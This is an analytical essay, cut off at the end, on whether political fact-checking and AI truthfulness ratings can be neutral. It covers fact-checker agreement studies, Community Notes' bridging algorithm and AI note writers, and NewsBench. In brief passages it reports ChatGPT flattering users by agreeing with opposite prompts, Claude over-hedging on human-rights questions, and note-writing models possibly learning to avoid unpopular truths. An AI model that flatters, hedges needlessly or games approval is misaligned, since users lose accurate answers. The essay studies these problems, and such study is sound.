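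Political scientists have argued more directly about whether fact-checking can be objective. In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, Uscinski and Butler (2013) accused fact-checkers of treating a statement containing several facts as a single fact, and of rating predictions as accurate or inaccurate before the predicted events had happened. They thought these practices showed that fact-checkers naively assume political facts are unambiguous, so anyone who disputes them must be lying.

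Barack Obama's promise "If you like your health care plan, you can keep it" shows the problem with rating predictions. According to IVN, a US political news site, a PolitiFact journalist rated it true in 2008, and the same journalist announced it as the Lie of the Year in 2013. In 2008 the plan was still a candidate's proposal, so there was no law to check the promise against.

In *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, Amazeen (2015) replied that Uscinski and Butler made fact-checking look worse than it is by drawing examples from organisations that do not do it regularly or consistently. Amazeen also objected that they generalised from anecdotes without supporting numbers. Amazeen presented a study in which fact-checkers reached highly consistent verdicts, and argued that fact-checkers have an important role as long as unambiguous deception continues.

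In a rejoinder the same year, *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)*, Uscinski (2015) objected that fact-checkers might agree because they share political biases, not because they have all found the truth. Uscinski also argued that Amazeen had ignored the difference between verifiable facts and contestable claims about causes or the future.

Later studies mostly support Amazeen on how often fact-checkers agree. *“Fact-checking” fact checkers* (2023) examined 22,349 articles from Snopes and PolitiFact and found 749 matching claims. After adjusting for minor differences in the ratings, it found only one pair of conflicting verdicts. Lim found less agreement. An abstract of the working paper, reproduced in *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017) on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect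 agreement. The published version adds that the two fact-checkers agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods. The studies are easier to reconcile if most of the disagreement is about claims between clearly true and clearly false, where an adjustment for minor differences would hide it.

Agreement among fact-checkers does not resolve Uscinski's objection about shared bias, because their verdicts would match just as well if they all leaned the same way. The objection is much stronger for claims about what caused a recession than for easy questions, such as whether a quotation is accurate, which an outsider can check against the recording.

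### Five AI models and 997 claims

Language models now do some of this work, and they too disagree with one another. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Jordanov, Yordanov and Jordanova, August 2026) compares them on behalf of Lenz, a fact-checking platform whose chief executive is the lead author. The company has an obvious interest in showing that one chatbot's verdict is not enough, but it has released its data and code.

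The team gave 1,000 recent claims from Lenz users to models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and xAI. All five models could search the web, and each had to rate every claim True, Mostly True, Mixed, Mostly False or False. All five gave usable answers on 997 claims, and they disagreed on 63% of those. The widest gap between ratings was one step, such as True against Mostly True, on 40% of the 997 claims, and two steps or more on 23%. One model chose True and another False on only 3%.

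The verdicts were therefore still strongly related. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, was 0.77 when small disagreements counted less than large ones. That is below 0.80, the usual minimum for relying on a set of raters. The models split on 66% of political claims, which was between the rates for health claims (75%) and historical claims (54%).

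Jordanov and colleagues accept that vague labels explain part of the disagreement. When most of the panel chose True, all five models agreed 54% of the time, but when most chose Mostly True, all five agreed only 5% of the time. The models also used the scale differently. Google's model chose one of the two extreme labels for 83% of claims and Perplexity's for 43%, so they would often have disagreed on the label even if they had read the evidence in the same way. The study's argument that at least one model must be wrong whenever the models disagree on a claim is too strong, because sometimes both True and Mostly True are reasonable.

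Vague labels don't explain why one model called a claim true and another called it false. One of the widest splits was over whether slavery is illegal in every country, which one model rated True, two rated Mostly True and two rated False. But defenders of this view also object to the vagueness itself. If nobody can say exactly where "mostly true" begins, the rater has to decide, and two raters who follow the same written rules can give a politician different scores. The study gives no evidence that the models' choices were political. It had no human verdicts for comparison, did not test whether the models favoured either party, and ran each claim only once per model, so some of the splits may be due to chance.

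### Approximate neutrality

Fisher and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about AI systems in general. They argue that neutrality is not only difficult to verify but impossible, for several reasons. A commitment to neutrality already favours values such as tolerance and civility. Moderate views are a political position too. Staying silent tends to help whichever side is stronger. There are also technical obstacles, because training data and the people who rate a model's answers can both be biased, and a model that is neutral on average can still sometimes give a slanted answer.

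These arguments are more convincing for opinions than for facts. If the unemployment rate is 4%, reporting 4% is not a moderate position between a party that says 2% and one that says 6%. In ratings, value judgements enter mostly through the choices made around the fact.

Fisher and colleagues propose eight ways to approximate neutrality, each with drawbacks. For a single answer, a system can refuse, give related information without answering directly, present all reasonable views, or answer and disclose its bias. Across many answers, it can treat all users and topics alike, adapt to each user's politics, or publish documentation of its leanings. The eighth approach is to have many systems with different biases, so that people can choose among them.

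Some of these carry over to truthfulness ratings. A rater can leave a contested claim unrated, apply the same rule to everyone, or publish its methods. Adapting ratings to each user's politics would mean giving up a common rating, as would letting users name their own trusted sources.

The paper also includes a small test of current models, which shows how hard it is to measure neutrality without taking positions. Fisher and colleagues decided in advance how models should respond to each type of question. For questions based on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, they wanted a direct answer rather than a range of views. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several views on 68.8% of these questions, which they counted as excessive caution. Treating human rights as beyond debate is a value judgement, even if many people would agree with it. The researchers openly call the desired responses subjective.

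They also acknowledge the alternative view that some kinds of neutrality may be possible for people who accept the values behind those kinds of neutrality. A rating could then be neutral between the parties even if it isn't neutral about everything.

### Whether the value judgements are partisan

The best reply to this argument is that a value judgement need not be partisan. In Rudner's drug example, the demand for strong evidence depends on the belief that poisoning people is bad, which progressives and conservatives share. A rater who thinks a wrongful label is four times as bad as a missed falsehood will require 80% confidence before applying one. If the rater uses that threshold for everyone, the rating is procedurally neutral but not value-neutral, and procedural neutrality is probably what most people want from a fair rater.

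The reply works less well where the parties disagree about the harms. In the county election, one side may worry more about noncitizens voting and the other about false rumours that discourage people from accepting the result. In the US, Republicans have also tended to complain more about censorship and Democrats more about misinformation, which amounts to a disagreement over W and M in general. There may be no ratio that both sides would accept, and a rater who picks one will please one side more than the other, even without meaning to.

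Even a shared ratio can be abused if raters choose it after seeing the claims. Raising the threshold for rating a claim false from 50% to 90% spares every claim whose probability of being false lies between those figures. If most of those claims come from one party, a rater who knows this can help that party with what looks like a technical adjustment.

### Fixing thresholds in advance

Raters can prevent that abuse by publishing the threshold before they see the claims. This is close to what Rudner recommended. He thought scientists could become objective only by being precise about which value judgements they were making, not by ignoring them. A published threshold also lets critics recalculate the results with a different one. If a politician's record looks equally bad at 50% and 90%, the choice between those thresholds does not explain the result.

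A rater can also settle some of the other choices in advance. It can commit to checking every tenth factual claim in a debate, or name the experts and the majority required before consulting them. It can also announce how it will weigh murders against thefts, though few people would accept any particular weighting. Words like "oppress" are more difficult, because politicians will always find new ones that no list of definitions covers.

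Fixed thresholds also leave raters free to adjust their probability estimates. A rater who has promised to label only claims that are at least 90% likely to be false can settle on 91% instead of 89% for a claim they want to label. To limit this kind of influence, researchers often hide information that could sway a judgement. Douglas supports such blinding but points out that it could not fully work for the rat livers, because the slides from the two highest doses also showed signs of liver poisoning that the pathologists would recognise. Blinding has the same limitation for political claims. Removing the candidate's name from the claim about noncitizens on the voter rolls would not hide which party the claim helps. It is safer to get estimates from people who want different answers and see whether they agree.

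## The view that agreement across political groups makes a rating neutral

The third main view holds that a verdict is neutral if people who usually disagree accept it. When people who want different answers reach the same verdict, their politics probably did not decide it. Supporters can admit that every rating contains value judgements, as long as no verdict rests on values that only one side holds. They also don't have to name an authority on the facts, because they measure agreement instead.

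The largest working example is Community Notes, the system on X in which users write short corrections to posts and other users vote on them. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who run Community Notes, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since introduced similar systems.

### How Community Notes chooses what to show

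Twitter (now X) began a pilot called Birdwatch in January 2021. Contributors rated each proposed note as helpful or not helpful, and a "somewhat helpful" option was added later. An early version recommended a note if 84% of its ratings were favourable. Under that rule, a large enough majority could publish notes without any support from the other side.

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, replaced it with a formula that predicts how each rater will rate each note, on a scale from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful):

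predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

The overall mean reflects how generous ratings are in general, and the rater intercept reflects how generous this rater is. The two factors place the rater and the note on a single scale of viewpoints. Their product raises the predicted rating if they have the same sign and lowers it if they have opposite signs. The note intercept reflects how helpful people find the note after the model accounts for their leniency and viewpoint. X uses only the note intercept to decide whether to show the note.

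The program has no information about who is on the left or the right. It adjusts all these numbers until its predictions fit the actual ratings as closely as possible, so raters who vote alike end up with similar factors. It also penalizes large numbers, and the penalty is five times as heavy for intercepts as for factors. If a difference in viewpoint can explain a note's ratings, the program will therefore attribute them mostly to the factors and not to the note's intercept. A note gets a high intercept only if raters with different viewpoints like it.

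The 2022 version had four steps:

1. Drop notes with fewer than 5 ratings and raters with fewer than 10.
2. Fit the formula and label each note. An intercept of at least 0.40 means "helpful", one of −0.08 or lower means "not helpful", and anything in between means "needs more ratings".
3. Remove raters whose early votes matched these labels less than 66% of the time, along with raters who had written too many poor notes.
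4. Fit the formula again to the remaining ratings and apply the same cut-offs.

A note that one side strongly favors can lose. Suppose 80 left-leaning raters, each with a factor of −1, and 20 right-leaning raters, each with a factor of +1, rate two notes. The overall mean is 0.25, and the raters' intercepts are 0 because they are all equally lenient. We ignore the penalties.

| | Note A | Note B |
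|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning raters who find it helpful | 95% | 70% |
| Right-leaning raters who find it helpful | 5% | 70% |
| All raters who find it helpful | 77% | 70% |
| Note factor | −0.45 | 0 |
| Note intercept | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Result | Not shown | Shown |

For Note A, the formula gives 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.45 = 0.95 for the left and 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.45 = 0.05 for the right, which matches the votes. Note A would win a simple vote, but its intercept is too low because most of its support goes into the factor. Note B doesn't divide the raters, so all of its support above the overall mean goes into the intercept.

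Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, tested the method by showing notes to samples of Twitter users outside the pilot. Compared with simpler selection rules, it chose notes that Democrats found about 3 percentage points more helpful and Republicans about 10 points more helpful. In a later survey, people who saw the chosen notes were about 26% less likely to agree with the misleading post, with no significant difference between the parties. Selecting notes by agreement among contributors with different viewpoints narrowed the partisan gap in approval, but nearly 80% of Democrats still found the notes helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans.

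The third step is harder to defend because it measures a rater's quality by how often the rater votes with the eventual outcome. It therefore can't distinguish a rater who is often right when the crowd is wrong from a careless one. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) proposes giving each rater a separate quality score within the formula, partly to make the system harder to manipulate.

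### Whether agreement tracks the truth

The formula does not measure accuracy. If 90% of raters on each side call a false note helpful, the note gets an intercept of 0.65 in the example above, and X shows it. Requiring agreement protects against errors that appeal to only one side, but not against errors that both sides share, such as the "cherished illusions" that worry critics of official truthfulness standards.

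Such shared errors appear to be uncommon among published notes, at least those about COVID-19 vaccines. A 2024 study by Matthew Allen and colleagues, cited by Miller and colleagues, found that 97% of the vaccine notes it examined were entirely accurate.

Experiments also suggest that politically mixed groups of laypeople judge accuracy fairly well. For *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (2021), Jennifer Allen and colleagues obtained 796 links from Facebook. The selection favoured civic and health topics, widely shared posts and articles that Facebook's software had flagged as probably misleading. The team removed dead links and articles whose headline and opening lines made no factual claim, then drew 207 articles at random from the remaining 463. Three professional fact-checkers researched all 207, and 1,128 Americans each judged 20 of them from only the headline and opening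 lines.

The researchers grouped the lay ratings into small juries balanced between Democrats and Republicans. A jury's average rating matched the fact-checkers' average about as closely as the fact-checkers matched one another, with a correlation of roughly 0.6. Pennycook and Rand had found a closer match for whole outlets in *Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality* (2019). They asked nearly 2,000 Americans how much they trusted 60 news sources. When they weighted Democrats and Republicans equally, the public's ratings correlated at 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers.

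These results are evidence that fact-checkers' verdicts aren't mostly partisan, since juries that were half Republican ranked the articles in much the same way. They don't rule out a smaller bias, because a correlation can stay high even if fact-checkers are consistently a little too harsh on one side. The juries also did as well as the professionals, but this is weaker evidence than it might seem, because a correlation of 0.6 between fact-checkers leaves a lot of disagreement.

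An average is also a weaker test than the one Community Notes uses. If Democrats give an article 6 out of 7 for accuracy and Republicans give it 2, the balanced average is 4, the same as if everyone had given it 4. A balanced jury stops either party from outvoting the other, but its average rating may be a midpoint that neither party accepts.

### More than one line of division

Wojcik and colleagues gave each rater a single factor because a second barely improved predictions on their small dataset. They expected to add more factors as the number of contributors grew, but X's system still uses one. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) tested whether one factor was still enough by refitting the basic formula to 212.9 million ratings of 2.3 million notes.

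A test of whether extra factors captured something real used a newer set of 55.7 million ratings, with 2% held back and predicted from the rest. The typical error was 0.377 with no factor, 0.309 with one, 0.290 with two and 0.289 with three. A second factor therefore adds real information, but a third adds almost nothing.

Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the first factor as left versus right and the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. They base the second label mainly on the notes about COVID and Ukraine, which lie furthest out on that scale. They also show that a rater's score on the second factor, estimated only from notes on other topics, helps predict how that person rated COVID and Ukraine notes. This is good evidence that raters differ in a second way that isn't tied to one topic, but weaker evidence that the difference is trust in institutions,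 because the factor in that test matched the supposed trust scale only loosely.

A second division matters because a note can appeal to both parties and still divide people. For example, a note that quotes a health agency to correct a claim about vaccines might seem helpful to progressives and conservatives who trust the agency, but not to people in either party who distrust it. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided left from right, X showed 71.5% of those that also caused little division on the second scale, but only 11.7% of those that divided raters most on it.

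Adding a second factor alone would not get these notes published. Their intercepts are low with or without it, and some of the notes may be less helpful. X would first have to choose a new rule. It could require support from both ends of both scales, which is stricter than the present rule, or from both ends of either scale, which is more lenient. The ratings can show which divisions exist, but someone still has to decide which divided groups must agree for a verdict to count as neutral.

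### Accurate notes that never appear

X had published 10.85% of the notes that Andreou and Sirivianos studied. The share was 27.2% for notes about scams and fraud, 9.0% for COVID and vaccines, 8.7% for climate, 7.4% for elections and 6.7% for immigration. Many unpublished notes are probably bad, and others received too few ratings. But an accurate note about immigration is evidently much less likely to be published than one about a fake giveaway, because raters on both sides want to stop fraud.

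The designers partly intended this, since Wojcik and colleagues said they would rather miss good notes than show bad ones. The absence of a note is therefore very weak evidence about whether a post is true, though readers may assume otherwise. Andreou and Sirivianos cite a 2020 experiment by Pennycook and colleagues in which warnings on some false headlines made the unmarked ones look more accurate. A party whose falsehoods mostly concern polarised topics would benefit from this, even though the rule is the same for everyone. This is one reason to be cautious about counts of whose posts get flagged.

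The rule makes it difficult for one side to publish a note alone, but it also gives each side something close to a veto. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that refuted a baseless story about Jacqueline Kennedy and methamphetamine. The note earned a "helpful" rating in about three hours. Shadow of Ezra, the account behind the story, then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to vote the note down, and after about a day it had lost that rating. The timing doesn't prove that the campaign worked. Columbia's Tow Center found at least twenty other such appeals by this channel and one other. In a simulation, Truong and colleagues (2025) found that small coordinated groups could influence which notes appear.

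### AI-written notes and ratings as a training signal

In June 2025, Li, De and colleagues proposed in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* that language models write notes alongside people, while only people rate them. The ratings would help train the models to write better notes, a method the researchers call reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF). X admitted the first AI note writer that September.

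A year later, according to Miller and colleagues, X was showing 86% more notes a day. In June 2026 a single system, SpaceXAI's Community Writer, wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed. Its notes received only 22% of the ratings, partly because it quickly deletes notes that get poor early ratings.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran a different AI writer on X and got more mixed results. Raters found 13.07% of its notes helpful enough to show, compared with 18.02% of human notes, but they rejected 1.12% of its notes, compared with 4.13% of human notes. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI because its notes tended to arrive later and collect fewer ratings, which lowers their scores.

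Past votes shape almost every stage of the Community Writer. One of its two writing models is a version of Grok trained further on what raters had found helpful. A separate model discards drafts that it predicts are unlikely to earn the "helpful" label. Another filter compares each draft with 100 recent successes and 100 recent failures. After submission, a deletion model checks the incoming votes every minute, grouped by the raters' viewpoints, and can remove a note after as few as three ratings.

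Human raters still decide which notes X shows, but software trained on earlier votes now selects many of the notes they vote on. In X's largest feed of candidate posts, the Community Writer drafted notes for 76,787 posts in four weeks and submitted notes for 8,981 of them. Some of the rejected drafts had poor sources. Others may have been accurate but rejected because the software predicted they would divide raters, and raters never got to vote on them.

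Training on agreement also teaches a model to write what both sides will accept, which matches what is true only to the extent that raters check the facts. Miller and colleagues judge the Community Writer by its ratings, its speed and the number of views its notes receive. None of these measures can show whether a model has become more accurate or has learned to avoid subjects on which accuracy is unpopular.

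### Maximum equal approval

Community Notes rates short corrections, but the same idea can apply to a chatbot's answers. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposes that an AI system asked about a controversial topic should give the answer with "maximum equal approval". As many people as possible on each side should say it fairly includes their perspective, and the percentage should be the same on both sides. People don't have to agree with the answer or prefer it to one that takes their side. Stray, a researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes this as a way to quantify Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy.

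Stray's example is the question of whether the war in Gaza was a genocide. A small language model gave three answers when asked repeatedly. The first concluded that it was not, the second concluded that it might be, and the third set out the arguments for each position. Stray expects the third to do best but says only a survey could confirm this, and that even the best answer might win approval from just 20% of each side.

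Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) later made the definition precise in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. Each answer has two approval scores, s₁ and s₂, one from each side. They first discard every answer that some other answer beats on one side without doing worse on the other. From the remaining answers, which economists call the Pareto frontier, they choose the one with the smallest gap |s₁ − s₂|. Without the first step, they could choose an answer that both sides dislike equally, because its gap is also zero.

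The team tested the idea on 20 US policy disputes, including abortion, gun control and immigration. They took 200 questions from Reddit posts, some neutral and some angry, and collected eight responses to each. Five were ordinary answers from GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT also wrote one answer for each side and one balanced answer with a paragraph for each side. Each of 7,434 Americans gave their position on four issues and rated one response on each issue. The table shows average approval for some of these responses, from 0 (strong disapproval) to 1 (strong approval).

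| Response | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, ordinary answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude, ordinary answer | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok, ordinary answer | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |

Grok's ordinary answers were as even as the balanced ones, but both sides liked them less, and they reached the frontier on only one of the 20 issues. The balanced answer was the maximum equal approval answer on 12 issues. On average, each side's approval of the balanced answer was only 0.06 lower than its approval of an answer written to please that side, though the gap was far larger for conservatives on abortion.

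When asked whether a response was fair, however, participants rated an answer that argued only for their own side at most 2% higher on average than a balanced one. One side's fairness ratings are therefore poor evidence of neutrality, and most of the useful information comes from people the answer might annoy.

The study shows that opponents can agree on how to present a dispute over values, but not that they can agree on facts. Stray and colleagues deliberately asked about matters such as support for a carbon tax, not whether the climate is changing. They expect the method to encourage accuracy because each side will object to misleading arguments from the other, but they leave this for future research. A side might object just as strongly to an accurate argument that hurts its case, and the highest equal score could then go to an answer that omits or softens the inconvenient fact.

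False balance is the opposite danger. One participant rejected the balanced answer on school vouchers because "There are not two sides of this coin". This objection may be mere stubbornness on a question of values, but it would be fair if the question were about the shape of the Earth. Stray thinks an AI system normally need not hedge about the Earth's shape, but should include the best flat-Earth arguments if the user believes them, in the hope that the arguments for a round Earth will prove more convincing.

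Someone also has to decide which groups count as sides. Stray and colleagues suggest grouping a population by its opinions and choosing a number of positions, k, so that any like-minded group making up at least 1/k of the population is represented. With four positions, the threshold is 25%, so a false belief held by 30% of people would qualify, while a well-supported view held by 5% might not. Stray defends this kind of rule on the grounds that people, not their ideas, are owed equal respect. That is a reasonable basis for answering political questions but a much worse one for rating truthfulness, because a falsehood could escape the label "false" by becoming popular.

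### Expert panels and NewsBench

Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots, doubts that ordinary raters can judge the hardest political questions. The company argues in *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* that most people don't know enough to tell, for example, whether an answer about Iran's nuclear negotiations presents the strongest version of each argument. It instead uses a bipartisan network of former cabinet officials, congressional leaders, economists, journalists and national security veterans.

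These experts cannot read thousands of answers, so the company trains LLM judges to imitate them. Forum AI's *We're Teaching AI to Think Like World-Class Experts* describes the process. Staff interview the experts about what makes a good answer and turn their replies into written criteria. The experts apply these to real chatbot answers, and staff and experts together revise the criteria until the experts' verdicts are consistent. The company then calibrates the judges on the verdicts and the reasoning behind them.

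The judges' largest published test is NewsBench, which Forum AI released in May 2026. *Introducing NewsBench* reports results for 3,136 prompts and 12,542 responses from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. A response fails if it contains a factual error, clearly leans towards one party or relies on unsuitable sources, such as foreign state-controlled media. Ninety percent of the answers about the US midterm elections failed.

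The 90% figure counts factual errors, political lean and problems with sources together. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error, so more than half of all the election answers must have failed only for their lean or their sources. A correct answer can fail this way. For instance, Claude cited the Chinese state tabloid Global Times when asked what form of government the United States has. Avoiding such sources may be sensible, but a reader who hears that 90% of answers were flawed could easily assume that most were false.

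Across all topics, almost a quarter of responses failed the neutrality check. ChatGPT's failures leaned left about 16 times as often as right, Claude's 13 times and Gemini's 5 times, while Grok's leaned right 4 times as often as left. One test gave the models two opposite claims in separate prompts, that voter ID laws protect democracy and that they threaten it. Claude and Gemini discussed both claims without endorsing either. Grok took the right-wing position both times. ChatGPT agreed with whichever claim it received, which isn't neutral but looks more like flattery than a political lean.

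The LLM judges agreed with the experts' consensus 86% of the time. If that rate also applies to the neutrality check, they differ from the experts on 14 answers in 100, which is a large number when fewer than 25 in 100 fail. But random mistakes would make the left and right failures more equal, so they cannot explain ratios as lopsided as 16 to 1. Those ratios must reflect a political lean in either the chatbots or the judges and experts. The survey by Stray and colleagues supports the first explanation for GPT, Claude and Gemini, whose ordinary answers also pleased liberals more than conservatives. It found Grok close to even on average.

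The experts' criteria are meant to prevent false balance. Forum AI's *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics*, by Andy Hall, a Stanford political economist who advises the company, says a good answer presents all sides of a contested question but is decisive when the evidence is overwhelming. This avoids the main weakness of equal approval as a standard for facts, but it brings back the problem of deciding which questions are settled, which is left to the experts.

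Forum AI accepts that choosing its experts is "arguably the most consequential" part of the design. It wants members of both parties but says that bipartisan representation is not an end in itself, and that a perfectly balanced headcount can make it harder to find dispassionate, independent thinkers. It uses well-known experts instead of anonymous raters, arguing that they have reputations to protect. But the company decides who is dispassionate, and its leadership helps settle the hardest cases. It also has a commercial interest in finding faults, because it supplies expert-written content to fill the gaps it finds in AI systems.

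A panel chosen for its judgement may well be more accurate than a crowd, but its verdicts lack much of the persuasive force of agreement between opponents. X publishes its ratings data and its algorithm, so outsiders can check whether support for a note came from people who usually disagree. An expert panel could allow a similar check by publishing the verdicts of its Republican and Democratic members separately. If both groups marked the same answers as failing, it would matter much less who chose the panel.

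## Whether unequal results show bias

Fact-checkers, crowds and expert panels rarely find the two parties equally truthful. *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?* (Chuai, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2011 analysis which found that PolitiFact rated Republican statements false at three times the rate of Democratic ones. Critics treat such figures as proof of bias, while defenders reply that one side may be wrong more often. The ratio is compatible with both explanations.

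### The base-rate problem

How often a rater flags a side's claims depends on that side's base rate and on two kinds of error:

flag rate = (share of claims that are false × share of false claims caught) + (share of claims that are true × share of true claims wrongly flagged)

The table applies this formula to 100 claims from each of two sides, A and B.

| Rater | A's false claims | B's false claims | Flags for A | Flags for B |
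|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Catches every falsehood but also flags 11% of A's true claims | 10 | 10 | 19.9 | 10 |
| Misses half of A's falsehoods and makes no other mistakes | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Treats both sides alike but often flags true claims | 20 | 10 | 57 | 52 |

Suppose sides A and B each make 100 claims, and 20 of A's and 10 of B's are false. A perfect rater flags A twice as often as B. If each side instead makes 10 false claims, a biased rater that catches them all but also flags 11% of A's 90 true claims produces almost the same ratio, with about 20 flags for A and 10 for B. Someone who sees only the flags can't tell these cases apart. Equal totals don't rule out bias either, because in the first case a rater that misses half of A's false claims gives both sides 10 flags.

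The last row uses error rates from a real system. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compared GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, with PolitiFact's verdicts on 2,159 claims. At the chosen cut-off, the model caught 92.3% of the false or mostly false claims but cleared only 52.2% of the true or mostly true ones. If it made these errors equally often on both sides, a real two-to-one difference between them would appear as about 1.1 to one. The model may do better on ordinary true claims, because PolitiFact tends to check claims that sound doubtful.

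### Accuracy before balance

David Rand, an MIT professor who co-wrote several of the main studies on this question, argues that accurate fact-checking should flag one side more often if that side shares more falsehoods. In MIT Sloan's *Online content moderation*, he says that "even a completely politically neutral policy" against low-quality information would then penalise conservatives more.

The case for putting accuracy first is that readers use flags to decide whether to believe a claim, and equalising the totals adds mistakes. A quota would also reward dishonesty. If each party could receive at most 10 flags, a party that had reached its limit could double its falsehoods without being flagged again. This argument applies whichever party is worse, and Rand has said the basic point would be the same if liberals shared more misinformation.

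Critics answer that the argument is circular. The evidence that one side is wrong more often usually comes from fact-checkers, journalists and academics, whose own fairness is in dispute. A post on the website Science 2.0 compares this to astrologers reviewing papers for an astrology journal and finding that astrology works. The objection is sound, but if a rater's verdicts can't prove that the rater is fair, a lopsided count of them can't prove bias either.

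Verdicts alone reveal little about bias, as the study by Chuai and colleagues shows. The team collected 35,014 fact-checks that PolitiFact and Snopes published between 2008 and 2023. Compared with statements rated true, statements rated false had 88.1% higher odds of mentioning a Democrat and 26.5% lower odds of mentioning a Republican. They also tended to use angrier or more contemptuous language about Democrats, so the team classed them as more pro-Republican on average. The team concluded that the pattern could reflect either the fact-checkers' choices or a real difference in what the parties' supporters spread. Separating the two would probably require a representative sample of all the misinformation in circulation, which nobody has.

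Fact-checks are far from such a sample. *Fact-check?* (2026) reports that 39 professional organisations rated only 8% of 115,952 claims true. Users who ask Grok, the chatbot on X, to check posts evidently choose differently. Of the posts Grok judged either true or false, it judged 51.4% true. Fact-checkers look for falsehoods, so the share of a party's checked claims that turn out false is a poor guide to the accuracy of its other claims.

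### News links and Twitter suspensions

One way to avoid the circularity is to use judges with no obvious reason to favour the left. *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) describes a study that Mosleh, Rand and three colleagues published in Nature. They sampled 9,000 Twitter users from 100,000 who had shared election hashtags in October 2020. Half of the sample had used a Trump hashtag and half a Biden one. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group.

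The researchers then examined the news links these users had shared in the month before the election. They asked eight professional fact-checkers and a politically balanced group of laypeople to rate the trustworthiness of 60 news sites, 20 each from the mainstream, hyper-partisan and fake-news categories. With either set of ratings, the Trump group shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites.

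According to Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?*, the lay group had 970 members, and the Trump group still shared more low-quality links when only the Republican members' ratings counted. This is the study's best evidence, because Republican raters have little reason to mark down Republicans' favourite outlets. The balanced panel also gave relatively high ratings to the New York Post and the Daily Mail, as well as to The New York Times, and its lowest ratings to sites such as Before It's News, so it did not simply distrust conservative media.

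The study therefore makes it hard to blame the difference in sharing on liberal raters. It is weaker evidence on whether the suspensions were fair, because Twitter suspends accounts for many reasons and the researchers didn't know why it had suspended these. The similarity between the two ratios, 4.4 and four, proves nothing, because one compares suspended accounts and the other compares shared links. *New Studies Shed Light on Misinformation, News Consumption, and Content Moderation* (Iyer, 2024) reproduces the study's conclusion that politics was not a "unique predictor" of suspension. Trump supporters also shared more low-quality news, so the data can't isolate the effect of their politics. Mosleh accepts that some bias by the platform remains possible.

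Rating whole sites is also a rough way to measure falsehood. An unreliable site can publish a true article, and people may distrust a site only because they have never heard of it.

### Which party's posts get Community Notes

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, looked at individual posts instead. They analysed 218,382 English-language notes that X users proposed between January 2023 and June 2024. They inferred each poster's party mainly from the accounts the poster followed. Their proxy for a post being misleading was that its note had won enough support from raters who usually disagree.

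| | On Republicans' posts | On Democrats' posts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of proposed notes | 60.05% | 39.95% |
| Proposed notes that raters found helpful | 10.41% | 6.78% |
| Share of helpful notes | 69.79% | 30.21% |

The ratio rises from 1.5 to one among proposed notes to 2.3 to one among helpful ones. Renault and colleagues consider this increase important because, if Democrats had been proposing notes on Republican posts merely out of dislike, requiring agreement across viewpoints should have removed many of those notes and narrowed the gap. The requirement did remove most notes on Joe Biden's posts, where only 13 of 1,011 succeeded, but overall, notes on Republicans' posts were more likely to succeed than notes on Democrats' posts.

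The result doesn't depend entirely on how the researchers identified the parties. Their two main methods, used separately, gave ratios of 1.7 and 2.1. Republicans also received most of the helpful notes in every topic group, from 63.7% on the economy to 81.9% on health.

Posting volume doesn't explain why Republicans receive more notes. Renault and colleagues drew 474,394 random posts containing the word "the" and found that Democrats posted more than Republicans, even after Elon Musk bought the platform. But a random post may not make a factual claim, so this sample doesn't show which party makes more factual claims. If Republicans do, the parties' error rates per claim could differ by less than 2.3 to one.

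In an opinion piece, Science 2.0 replied that the study shows only that people catch Republicans more often, not that Republicans are wrong more often. Science 2.0 also wrongly said that the researchers had never seen the algorithm that selects notes. The code is published, and outside researchers have rerun it and reproduced 99.7% of the notes' statuses.

The post's stronger argument is that agreement means little unless the raters are diverse. Because the algorithm infers viewpoints only from votes, "both sides" might mean the left and the centre if few conservatives took part. Democrats' greater approval of the selected notes in Twitter's early survey suggests some imbalance, at least in 2022. Renault and colleagues therefore go slightly too far in saying that political bias among raters can't explain their result, though only a very unbalanced pool of raters could explain all of it.

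### Posts that nobody checks

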